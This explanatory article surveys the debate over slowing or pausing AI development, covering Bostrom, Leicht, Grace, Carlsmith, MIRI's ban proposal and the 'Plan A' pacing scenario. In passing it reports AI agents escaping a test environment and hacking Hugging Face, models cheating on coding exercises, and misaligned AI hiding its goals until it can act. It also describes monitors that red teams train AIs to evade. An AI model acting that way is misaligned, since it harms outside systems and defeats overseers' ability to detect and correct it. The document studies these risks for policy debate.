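# Whether slowing AI development could lead to worse outcomes

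## What slowing AI means, and when one path counts as worse

Proposals to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) start from the worry that companies are making AI systems more capable faster than researchers learn to control them and governments learn to oversee them. A slower pace would leave more time to prepare. Since 2023, more than 100,000 people, including some who build the most capable systems, have signed statements asking for a pause, a ban, or the means to slow down later. Many opponents also fear disaster, but they argue that a slowdown could put less careful developers in the lead, cause a sudden jump in capability when it ends, or prolong other dangers that advanced AI might remove.

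### Basic terms

*Superintelligence* is AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", in the words of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a looser term for AI that rivals the best humans at almost any task. The *frontier* means the most capable models at a given time and the companies that build them.

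*Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers intend. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that misalignment may show up only once a system has more autonomy or capability. Misalignment becomes more worrying when combined with *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

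An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what the future could have been worth. In *Supplement*, a companion to an essay series on the long-run future, the philosopher MacAskill (2026) uses a stricter definition that counts only a near-total loss of value this century. Under that definition, a future in which humanity survives but achieves little of what it could have does not count as an existential catastrophe, so it needs a separate measure.

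### Kinds of slowdown

A *slowdown* is any deliberate reduction in the speed at which AI becomes more capable, from a small delay to a full stop. A *pause* stops some kind of AI development for a time. *Pacing* means speeding up or slowing down frontier development according to how well safety keeps up. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) includes three things under "slowing down": less AI progress in general, a shift of effort from riskier work to other work, and a halt to some kinds of work until there is strong confidence in their safety.

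Proposals also differ in who acts, and at what stage. In the simplest case, one company holds back. The philosopher Carlsmith describes two ways to do this in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. A company that is ahead can "burn a lead", using its head start to work on safety without falling behind, or it can drop out of the race and accept that others will pass it. Neither requires anyone else's consent, but burning a lead works only as long as the lead lasts, and dropping out leaves the remaining companies as dangerous as before. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, briefly paused its own model training in July 2026 after its AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

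In a national moratorium, a government stops some activity inside its borders. It can target the training of large models or something that training needs, such as data centers. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, reported that a push for a data center moratorium was going mainstream among Democrats in the US House of Representatives. A national moratorium binds every company in the country, but an international ban would also bind companies elsewhere. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has gathered more than 134,000 signatures since 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

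A speed limit caps the rate of AI development without stopping it. By early 2023, OpenAI had suggested that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used to create new models. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement in late 2026.

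Finally, a company can build a system and wait before deploying it. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, cites a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release. Waiting delays the use of a model, but it slows the growth of capability only if it also delays work on the next one. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, therefore divides the time to launch into the years until AGI is ready and any deliberate pause after that. Under many of the assumptions he tries, he recommends shortening the first period and lengthening the second.

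The 2023 forum post *How to think about slowing AI* rates a strong global treaty as great, strong US regulation as good, and an immediate US moratorium as bad. It rates joint restraint by the leading companies as great shortly before dangerous systems arrive, but bad in 2023, because it would have used up their lead too early. By July 2026, leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, which weakens the case for saving the lead for later.

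### Three measures of a path

A *path* is the course of AI development and its long-run results, including who builds the technology, how, and under what institutions. People who call one path worse than another may be using any of three measures.

The most familiar measure for comparing paths is the chance of existential catastrophe. A second is the value of the future if humanity avoids catastrophe, which depends on things like who holds power and whose values guide the use of AI. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the opening essay of MacAskill's series, combines the two. If *S* is the probability of avoiding catastrophe and *F* is the value of the future in that case, as a share of the best feasible future, then the expected value of the future is roughly *S* × *F*. With *S* at 80% and *F* at 10%, the product is 8%. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would raise the product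 to 10%, and so would raising *F* to 12.5%.

The result depends heavily on the low figure for *F*, a philosophical judgment that is hard to check. For someone who puts *F* at 80%, only a perfect future would match the benefit of removing all the risk.

The third measure is the fate of people now alive. It is the only measure that matters on a *person-affecting view*, which judges an outcome by how it affects people who already exist. On an *impersonal view*, the lives of all possible future people count too, and they vastly outnumber the living. Bostrom illustrates the person-affecting view with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. He assumes that people now alive have 40 more years on average, and that medicine after a successful launch would keep death rates at those of healthy 20-year-olds, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is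 the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or when *x* is below about 97%.

Few people would accept that gamble on behalf of humanity, and Bostrom does not say they should. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, though it might be one component of a more plausible view. Grace had noted in 2022 that a late arrival is "fine for posterity" but could lead to the deaths of people alive today, and she listed this among the less altruistic motives for opposing a slowdown.

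A slowdown can improve one measure while worsening the others. Suppose launching superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and a ten-year slowdown would cut that risk to 15%. Suppose also that enforcing the slowdown concentrates power, so *F* falls from 10% to 9%. At Bostrom's death rates, about 22% of people now alive would die during the ten years.

| Measure | Launch now | Launch after ten years |
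|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe | 20% | 15% |
| Value of the future if humanity avoids catastrophe | 10% of the best | 9% of the best |
| Average remaining life of people now alive | 1,120 years | about 936 years |

The slowdown makes catastrophe less likely, but *S* × *F* falls from 8% to 7.65%, and people now alive lose years of life on average. Different assumptions can reverse both results. If people used the extra time to improve institutions and *F* rose to 11%, *S* × *F* would rise to 9.35%. A three-year slowdown that halved the risk to 10% would lengthen the average remaining life to about 1,170 years.

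### The comparison that matters

A particular slowdown makes things worse if the outcome is worse than it would have been without that slowdown, starting from the same companies, governments, chips and knowledge. Comparing the world before and after the slowdown is misleading because AI, its builders and their rivals would have changed anyway.

The six-month pause that campaigners requested in 2023 illustrates why a pause should be compared with what would have happened without it. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that most participants in a debate that year thought companies would need more than six months to prepare to train their next big models anyway. If they were right, no such training would have started in those six months even without a pause, but someone comparing the start of the pause with its end would have credited the pause. A pause may also have helped even if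 AI is more dangerous at the end than at the start, since the danger could have grown more without it.

AI development carries risk whether or not it is slowed. Bostrom describes the choice as one between "different risky trajectories" and compares it to a heart patient's decision about surgery. Waiting carries a *state risk*, which accumulates for as long as the condition lasts, while surgery carries a *transition risk*, which is incurred once. The patient may find a better surgeon by waiting, but every month of delay adds a small chance of death.

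Whether slowing down leads to a worse outcome also depends on what others do. In an example of Carlsmith's, two countries could each build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is certain to rush, holding back raises the chance from 50% to 60%. If the rival will hold back as long as you do, holding back lowers it from 50% to 10%. Carlsmith concludes that the situation need not be a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does. Much of the disagreement about slowing AI is about which of these two situations the world is in.

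### The debate from 2023 to 2026

The first call to slow AI that reached a wide public was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published in March of that year. Its signatories asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies could not arrange the pause quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter eventually collected more than 31,000 signatures. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had no comment at first.

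The requested pause was narrower than many reactions to it implied. The institute said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) that other AI research and existing products could continue. It argued that six months was too short for rivals abroad to catch up. It conceded that the new laws and agencies it wanted would take longer than six months, but hoped that a pause would build the political will for them.

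That combination left the proposal with few defenders. When the Center for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted a debate on pausing AI later in 2023, every participant considered AI dangerous, yet the organizers found nobody to argue for the simple six-month pause. Some feared an *overhang*, a build-up of unused computing power or know-how that allows a sudden jump when a pause ends. Others expected a *selection effect*, in which the most safety-minded companies would be the most likely to comply, so the lead would shift toward the rest. Several participants preferred a different kind of slowdown, such as a short pause just before dangerous systems arrive, a pause until a regulator is in place, or a total stop. Nora Belrose argued for no pause at all. David Manheim, who favored regulation, came away persuaded that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values, and if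 he is right, evidence could in principle settle much of it.

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A week later, on July 28, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

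The statement opened with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026), and had 1,324 within days (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement.

The signatories did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Some coverage missed this, including the wire story in ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which reported that they urged the government "to slow the pace" of development. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who had spoken to many signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing later, but not a pause now. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further, writing beside his signature that "we must coordinate to slow down the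 race."

Critics asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves, and why executives who feared the race did not simply stop. Others suspected established companies of using safety to keep out competitors. Amodei and OpenAI made more detailed proposals in the autumn, but Amodei still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026) disagreed in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, arguing that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible because making the risk very small would take many years and an agreement with China.

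## The case that more time improves the outcome

Advocates of slowing down argue that the work needed to prevent a catastrophe cannot keep up with the present pace of AI development. They disagree about how much time that work needs and whether AI should keep improving in the meantime. Some would welcome a delay of a year or two, while others want a decade of slower progress or a ban with no fixed end.

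### From a short delay to a ban

When Grace wrote her essay in 2022, people who feared extinction from AI mostly tried to make it safe and dismissed the idea of slowing it. She thought the first guess about whether to try slowing it should be "a strong 'probably'", though she was undecided about particular measures. She argued that societies often hold back valuable technologies. For example, scientists barely pursue human cloning, although their countries have no explicit agreement to avoid it. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s. The bacterium killed 500,000 people a year worldwide during that time, so the ban also shows how much harm caution can do.

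Grace accepted that even huge efforts might delay AGI by only a couple of years. She still thought such a delay could be worthwhile, because each year gives humanity eight billion person-years, and only a tiny fraction of that time would have to go to useful work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want a worldwide ban. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides AI development into the time before AI could kill everyone and the time after. They argue that developers can test their methods and correct mistakes only in the first period, but the methods must work on the first try in the second, because a superintelligence that tried to kill humanity would succeed. They call crossing this gap "the greatest and most central difficulty" in aligning superintelligence, a line that *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone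 Dies"* quotes and disputes.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes the ban in detail. Countries would forbid any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. An international agency would monitor every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar agreement, led by the United States and China, that would leave people free to use current AI applications. If Anyone Builds It's *Resources for Chapter 13* describes the extra time a ban would provide as "ultimately finite", so humanity would still have to use that time well.

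In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's nonprofit, published a less restrictive plan. *AI 2040* presents "Plan A", a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, as "a recommendation, not a prediction". The authors think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

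Kokotajlo explained Plan A in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The two governments ban rapid recursive self-improvement, and AI improves at roughly the pace of recent decades. In the mid-2030s, all developers stop once AI is about as good as the best human experts, and those systems help to solve alignment. Companies publish how they train their models so that outsiders can look for dangers and other companies can catch up. The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo estimates that total catastrophe would still have about a 15% chance under the plan, a risk he accepts because he thinks every alternative is worse.

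### What the time would buy

Kokotajlo thinks a few months would not be enough for alignment research, partly because the worst failures may stay hidden. A misaligned AI that understands its situation could behave well until it no longer needed to. Developers may also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and retrain their systems with a different design.

Safer designs may also be slower. Today's models reason largely in written words, which people and monitoring software can read. A model that passed its internal numerical states directly from one step to the next might be several times more efficient, but its overseers could no longer read its reasoning. A company in a race has a strong reason to switch to that design. With more time, it could keep the readable one and clean up its training data, for example by removing coding exercises that have no honest solution.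 Training on those exercises teaches a model to cheat, because cheating is the only way to earn the reward.

Plan A would use the time in stages. Developers would first build controls strong enough to get useful work from AIs they do not fully trust. They would then study and retrain those AIs until they were honest in ordinary conditions. Next, vast numbers of these AIs would look for methods that still work for superintelligence. If they failed, the pause would continue. Kokotajlo doubts that humans working alone would finish in a decade.

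The extra time helps only if research produces methods that work on stronger systems and developers use them. Kokotajlo says that MIRI researchers expect the plan to fail earlier, when people approve human-level AIs that only seem aligned. That is one reason to prefer a ban to slower development.

Safety research can help even if a rival keeps racing. In one of Grace's models, unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival spends nothing on safety, but half of your safety work carries over to its system. Putting everything into safety lowers your chance of building AGI first from 50% to zero, but it is still the better choice in the model. If the danger falls in proportion to the safety work, the half that carries over cuts the risk of doom from 7% to 3.5%. The result depends on the rival using your research. If none of it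 carries over, you give up the race without making the rival's system any safer.

More time for testing helps only if the tests can reveal dangerous behavior and someone can stop a model that fails. Under Plan A, AIs from different companies would monitor one another. Separate teams would train AIs to evade the monitors, then fix any weaknesses they found. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, adds that researchers would deliberately create misaligned AIs under strict confinement to study their behavior. These controls would not contain a superintelligence, so the plan requires stopping well short of one.

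A delay helps prevent misuse of AI if defenders use it to develop vaccines and secure computer systems before attackers obtain more dangerous AI. They could do much of this with existing models. Kokotajlo guesses that even if AI stopped improving today, people would spend the next 20 years finding uses for it, with effects as large as those of the internet. He expects well-funded defenders with better AI to beat most criminals and terrorists. Biological weapons may be an exception, since one successful pathogen could do enormous harm before anyone had a vaccine. But Plan A also spreads advanced AI across many companies and countries, which could help attackers. Plan A would therefore confine the fastest AI-driven industry to closely monitored zones.

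**Law and treaties.** Arms control has taken years even when governments wanted it. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START treaty in 1991. For the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, governments could rely on an inspection agency that was already more than a decade old, but AI has no such agency. Alexander estimates that the technology to monitor data centers under Plan A would take one to two years to prepare. A delay is useful if governments use it to put legal powers, trained inspectors and working equipment in place.

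Grace added that international politics changes often, so each year brings new chances to cooperate with a rival. Relations can also get worse, but one favorable period is enough to agree on a treaty, provided the treaty lasts. She was less worried about ignorant regulators, because badly designed rules usually slow an activity down too. This is a good answer if people only want AI development to slow down, but deciding which systems are safe enough to build takes much more expertise.

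**Public understanding.** Public opinion can change quickly, as it did in February 2020 when the coronavirus spread. Grace argued that a one-year delay might therefore persuade people to grant several more years. Kokotajlo worries that AI companies are automating their own research before most other jobs, so the public may not see how capable AI has become until very late. Under Plan A, people would have access to systems close to the best, and to honest AI advisers that could help them judge policies. Better public understanding would improve the outcome only if it changed what governments did. Alexander calls this stage of the scenario a "pleasant fantasy" and says readers may reasonably doubt that the political will would appear.

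### Why advocates do not want to wait

Many people who support a pause would rather save it for later, because researchers would then have stronger AI to study and help them. A company or country with a small lead may want to save that lead for when the danger is greatest. An early pause that revealed no serious danger might also turn the public against another one.

The main reply is that nobody knows when the last safe moment will be. *If Anyone Builds It* rejects waiting because "We don't know where the critical thresholds are." *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* compares the situation to driving toward a cliff whose edge the driver cannot see, where braking early wastes some road but braking late can be fatal.

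Automated AI research would make it more dangerous to delay a pause. Suppose it speeds up progress tenfold, and governments need six months to agree on a pause and enforce it. In those six months AI would advance as far as it would have in five years at the old speed. People would also understand less about the AI they were pausing. Kokotajlo imagines researchers facing a design that one AI invented last week, based on a design that another AI invented two months earlier. In July 2026 his median forecast for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. In November his group said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed its development.

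Stopping may become harder for political reasons too. *Stop AI now* points out that every day AI companies grow richer, society depends more on their products, and the world has more chips and data centers. Supporters of an early pause add that pausing once would make it easier to pause again, and that many people oppose a pause because they think it is impossible.

Their opponents reply that the US government could order a handful of American companies to stop within days and work out the details later. It might do so after a frightening accident, but a hidden failure may give no warning. Practice may not always help, since pandemic lockdowns taught governments a great deal but also left many people opposed to repeating them.

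These arguments support preparing early more clearly than they support stopping early. Having laws, inspectors and monitoring equipment already in place would shorten the time between a warning and a pause, whenever the warning came. Most signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* took that position. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking such steps first and deciding on a ban later, because they think the danger is already clear and may not get much clearer before it is too late.

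### The objection that a pause stops learning

In the 2023 debate on pausing AI, Nora Belrose argued that a pause would damage the research its supporters wanted to protect. Nobody gets a complex system right on the first try, so developers have to see how it misbehaves, choose a correction and check whether the correction worked. A pause would have confined researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, and Belrose thought they had little left to learn from these because developers could already align them quite well.

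Belrose cited as evidence the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to experiment on. They worked mostly on theory, and MIRI later said that its efforts had failed. Progress came when companies built stronger language models and learned to train them on human ratings of their answers. That method made the models better behaved and more useful, so she doubted that alignment research could flourish if work on capabilities stopped.

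Belrose also had a reason to expect correction to keep working. Developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which no one can do with a human brain. The standard training method adjusts those numbers to improve the model's score. A secret plan to harm people would not improve the score, so she expected training to remove it. This reasoning fails if bad behavior raises the score, as it does in coding exercises that a model can pass only by cheating.

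The objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. A pause in 2026 would leave researchers with models that are far more capable than GPT-4 and that misbehave in ways they can study. The objection also applies more to a ban than to Plan A, under which developers would keep building stronger models for years and have longer to study each one.

Belrose's own argument can also support a slowdown. She thought that almost all the risk of catastrophe from misalignment came from sudden progress, which leaves no time to notice a problem and fix it. She expected progress to stay gradual without a pause, and feared that a pause would end in a sudden jump. If automated research is about to make progress sudden even without a pause, a slowdown may preserve the time to find and fix problems.

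Grace considered a similar argument in 2022, that safety research works best alongside advanced AI and that people should save any slowdown for later. She found it plausible but thought it could go either way. Bostrom agrees that safety work speeds up once an advanced system exists, so he often prefers developing it quickly and then pausing.

### Whether safety work carries over to stronger models

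Belrose's argument and those of her critics both depend on lessons from one model applying to the next, and so far many have. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that "we can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models." In the same article, the researcher Garriga-Alonso argues that alignment has turned out easier than people feared because developers can survive many failures and learn from them. He reasons that new models need so much capital that no single one will give its owner a decisive advantage.

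Anthropic has described a process in which developers test a model for signs of misalignment, correct its training and repeat until the signs disappear, then keep monitoring the model after release. The company hypothesizes that a reasonably small number of rounds will usually be enough. But a model that has learned to hide its misalignment would also show no signs.

OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in July 2026 supports both sides. Kokotajlo notes that earlier models had already shown each element of the incident. Some had cheated on tasks, and others had broken into computer systems when told to. Researchers who studied those models had therefore seen what stronger ones might do, but OpenAI's safeguards still failed to prevent the incident.

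No experiment can yet show whether today's alignment methods will work on superintelligence. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that they probably will not, because people cannot predict the properties of a system that can outthink them. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares assume a sharp line between superintelligence and everything before it. If abilities grow gradually, each model can provide evidence about the next. A commenter on the same piece replies that an AI that could confidently take over would still be in a new situation, even if it got there gradually. The successes so far come from systems that people could still correct, so they are good evidence about the next small step but much weaker evidence about an AI that could take over.

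### What the case depends on

For a slowdown to improve the outcome in the way its advocates expect, several things have to be true:

- Extra time changes the result in a substantial share of cases, because alignment is hard enough to need it but not so hard that it fails anyway.
- People use the time for work that makes advanced AI safer, and that work carries over to stronger systems.
- The slowdown reaches the most dangerous developers, or at least does not put them in the lead.
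- Developers do not respond to the limits by switching to methods that are harder to control.
- Progress does not return so quickly afterward that it cancels the time gained.
- Governments can enforce the limits without creating a lasting tyranny, and can lift them when the work is done.
- The delay reduces the danger of launching superintelligence by more than it adds in other dangers while the world waits.

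## The case that a slowdown puts AI on a worse path

A person can believe that safety research needs more time and still oppose a slowdown, because stopping AI development may change who continues it and how. Anton Leicht, a writer who used to work in German politics and AI policy, made this argument in *Press Play To Continue*, an essay for readers who care mainly, or even exclusively, about preventing a catastrophe. He published it on March 31, 2026, six days after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt data center construction.

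### The conditions Leicht wants to keep

Leicht thinks AI development is going better than anyone could reasonably have hoped. Developers found the key technical breakthroughs about as early as they could have, so their newest methods need nearly all the computing power available, leaving little to spare (a small "overhang"). Progress therefore has to wait for new chips and data centers, which gives people time to notice problems and correct them. Also, only companies with enormous, visible facilities can build frontier AI, so governments know whom to regulate.

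Leicht also likes that several private companies lead the field, rather than a government or a single monopolist. They have to compete for staff and customers, and he thinks this pressure has already made them respond to complaints about child safety and energy use. Democracies control most of the supply chain, so voters can influence AI through their legislatures. He considers this unusual for a new technology, and sees autocracies ahead in drones, robotics and modern missiles.

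Leicht prefers these conditions to starting over, though he does not claim that they make AI safe. He worries that nobody could restore them once they were gone. Investors who lose their money may not come back. People in San Francisco saw what AI could become before most others did, and that can happen only once. If development stopped and restarted, governments would know from the beginning how much was at stake.

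### Whether a pause deals new cards

*Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a pause is meant to gain time to improve the situation, and calls it "silly" to treat a pause as drawing a new situation at random.

Leicht replied in the comments that the criticism was fair and that his essay had not developed the idea well. He now described a pause as a biased redraw, in which the new conditions would tend to be worse than the old ones. Companies might be able to keep running today's models on existing computers, but he doubted that their finances could survive a pause, because the market depends on continued building. He expected some of the chips to go to other uses, but thought people would still pursue advanced AI because they now know it is feasible and would still want the revenue or the strategic advantage.

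People who still wanted to build AGI during a pause would look for other methods, perhaps ones designed to avoid detection by anyone enforcing it. Their projects would depend less on the multinational supply chain, so democracies would have less control over them. A small hidden group might succeed where only a giant company can today. A government might lead from the start, and the United States might not be the first country to take AGI seriously.

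The shock to investment is the most plausible step in this chain. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), the forum writer wolajacy attributes AI progress to better chips and growing investment, and notes that investment depends on momentum. A pause would therefore probably lead to an AI winter, a long period of scarce funding.

But a collapse in funding would also hold back the projects that Leicht fears, because developing new methods requires experiments, which need computing power and salaries. For AI to end up on his worse path, money has to leave today's companies while enough still reaches more dangerous developers. Governments could provide that money, since they do not need to make a profit. A shift to state-run development is therefore more plausible than a hidden project with few chips. Today's companies also already have a strong reason to look for a method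 that needs fewer chips, because they spend enormous sums on them.

Leicht's critic also denies that present conditions are so good. The critic argues that competition between companies drives the race, and that it matters little whether democracies lead if the race probably ends in extinction whoever is ahead. The critic expects the overhang to matter far less than the acceleration that will come when AI takes over research from people.

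Leicht's later writing lends some support to that last objection. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (November 2026) concedes that AI already moves too fast for institutions to keep up, and says that breakaway progress in 2027 has become more credible. If he is right, scarce computing power may soon stop holding AI to a pace at which people can correct mistakes, which was the main safety benefit of having little overhang. He still calls a pause a blunder, because development would resume from a worse position.

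### How much the new conditions would have to cost

Leicht's argument works if today's conditions are better than those after a pause, the pause would destroy them, and losing them would do more harm than the extra time would do good. Suppose the present path carries a 20% risk of existential catastrophe, and a pause would cut the risk to 15% if the favorable conditions survived but raise it to 30% if they did not. If *q* is the probability of losing those conditions, the risk after a pause is 15% + 15% × *q*, which is lower than 20% only when *q* is below one third.

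Now suppose that the present path carries a 90% risk of catastrophe. A pause would cut the risk to 70% if the conditions survived, but catastrophe would be certain if they were lost. The pause would then lower the overall risk whenever *q*, the chance of losing the conditions, is below two thirds. The higher the initial risk, the less losing the conditions can add to it. This explains much of the disagreement between Leicht and his critic, who sees little worth protecting on the present path and complains that writers like Leicht say they take extinction seriously but then treat it as a rounding error.

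The favorable conditions might also fade without a pause. Leicht himself calls the present path "highly volatile", and governments are learning what AI can do whether or not anyone pauses. If the conditions would fade anyway, a pause sacrifices less.

The same conditions also make a slowdown easier to enforce, since inspectors can watch a few huge facilities more easily than many small ones. Carlsmith considers frontier AI's dependence on "a very specific supply chain" a significant source of leverage for anyone who wants to restrain it. That is a reason to act while the leverage lasts, but a badly designed pause could end it by giving other countries a reason to build their own supply chain.

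### Fourteen ways a pause can go wrong

Leicht describes one way a pause could backfire. Bostrom lists fourteen, not counting the delay in AI's benefits. The fourteen fall into four groups.

| Mechanism | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Development moves elsewhere | Work continues underground, in less scrupulous companies or in less cooperative states. An exemption for national security shifts it to the military. Parties to a treaty cheat, or accuse one another of cheating and come into conflict. |
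| The pause wastes time or adds danger | Companies fill in forms instead of reducing risk. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI leaps ahead when the pause ends. The world stays exposed for longer to existing AI and other dangers that better AI could reduce. A recession makes people gloomier and more inclined to fight over resources. |
| Politics turns against safety | The pause comes too early, and people refuse a later one. Nobody heeds the warnings, no catastrophe follows, and those who gave them lose credibility. Campaigners draw attention to AI's strategic value, and countries compete harder. Some campaigners turn to extremism. AI companies close ranks, and safety researchers lose money and influence. |
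| The limits outlast their purpose | Governments build a strong control apparatus to enforce the pause and become more totalitarian. A temporary pause turns into a permanent ban. |

Bostrom calls these dangers "many and quite plausible" but does not estimate how likely any of them is, so his list is more useful for designing a pause than for deciding whether to have one. In several of the cases he lists, the pause fails to stop dangerous development. Supporters can fairly reply that they are asking for a pause that works, but anyone deciding whether to campaign for one has to consider every kind of pause the campaign might produce.

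Five of the fourteen could result from the campaign for a pause, even if no government ever imposed one: bad regulation, discredited warnings, fiercer competition between countries, extremism and a backlash from the industry. By late 2026 campaigners had been asking for a pause for more than three years, so some of this harm may already have happened, and only the additional harm counts against continuing the campaign. Bostrom also thinks a failed campaign could have benefits, because governments and companies might spend more on safety research as a more acceptable alternative, or prepare more seriously for AGI.

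The danger of pausing too early has shrunk since 2023, because fewer people would call a pause pointless after OpenAI's Hugging Face incident.

### A leader's pause, a moratorium and an international ban

Some precautions against one danger increase another. Strict enforcement, for example, keeps development from moving elsewhere, but it also requires a control apparatus that might become oppressive. Bostrom therefore compares three kinds of pause.

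Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead by pausing once AGI becomes possible. Such a pause requires no regulator and is unlikely to become permanent, because it ends when a competitor catches up. If the reasons for waiting are very strong, the competitor may agree to stop too. But he finds it unclear who is ahead and puts any lead at a few months, which Kokotajlo thinks is too little for alignment research.

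A national moratorium can last longer, possibly longer than it should. It increases the risk of bureaucracy, of a shift to military development, and of leaders using AI to seize power in their own country. Bostrom thinks a moratorium that officials impose for practical reasons is less likely to become permanent than one that grows out of a mass movement against superintelligence. A government could instead let developers proceed once they met a safety standard. He thinks this might be better in theory, but that officials would struggle to define the standard precisely enough.

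An international ban with good verification and no military exemption could avoid some of the dangers of a national one. But if every country enforced it strictly, AI development could not continue anywhere, so the ban would be more likely to become permanent. If enforcement were weak, development would continue in covert programs and in the states least willing to cooperate. Bostrom suggests a more limited agreement for when American and Chinese projects are equally advanced and about to build dangerous systems. Both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed time, and inspectors would check that their biggest AI centers were idle.

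Bostrom prefers smaller pauses, which fits his view that a short delay just before deployment brings most of the safety benefit. Supporters of Plan A or a ban think alignment may take a decade or more. No company's lead lasts that long, so they have to accept more of the dangers on his list.

### Which pause politics would deliver

Advocates of a pause usually ask for an international treaty, because they accept that a pause in the United States alone could send AI development abroad. Leicht predicts that American politics would lead to a US-only pause instead, which he considers worse than no pause.

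His prediction is based on the US Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes. Moderates distrust ideas from both political extremes, and the data center bill was sponsored by the left-wing Sanders and drew some sympathy from the Republican Josh Hawley. Moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected it within hours, using terms such as "idiocy" and "China First". Leicht concludes that a pause could pass only if everyone with a grievance against AI united behind it, including people worried about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies.

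Almost all these groups have more voters and lobbyists than the people who fear extinction. He expects the measures that matter most for preventing extinction to be the first ones dropped in a compromise. Congress might impose a pause but not ban chip exports, or restrict the release of models but not their development inside companies. Politicians would also want a victory before the next presidential primaries, and a treaty would take much longer, so they would pass the domestic part and promise to deal with the rest later. Computing power, capital and talent would then move abroad, and a single country that refused to sign the treaty could become the new center of AGI development.

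The moratorium bill is a partial test of this prediction. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Bernie Sanders's Senate office presented the bill as "a reasonable pause" for the safety of humanity. A month earlier, the same office's *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction* had put land, water and electricity costs first. According to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, the moratorium would last until new laws dealt with climate effects, utility bills and lost jobs, and gave the public a share of AI companies' wealth.

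The coalition is about as mixed as Leicht describes. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* calls the bill's text "more scattershot" than Sanders's statements about AI safety, and counts similar proposals in at least 12 state legislatures. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, praises the bill as a strong example. Its *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* says a moratorium would give local governments and utility commissions time to protect residents from data center development.

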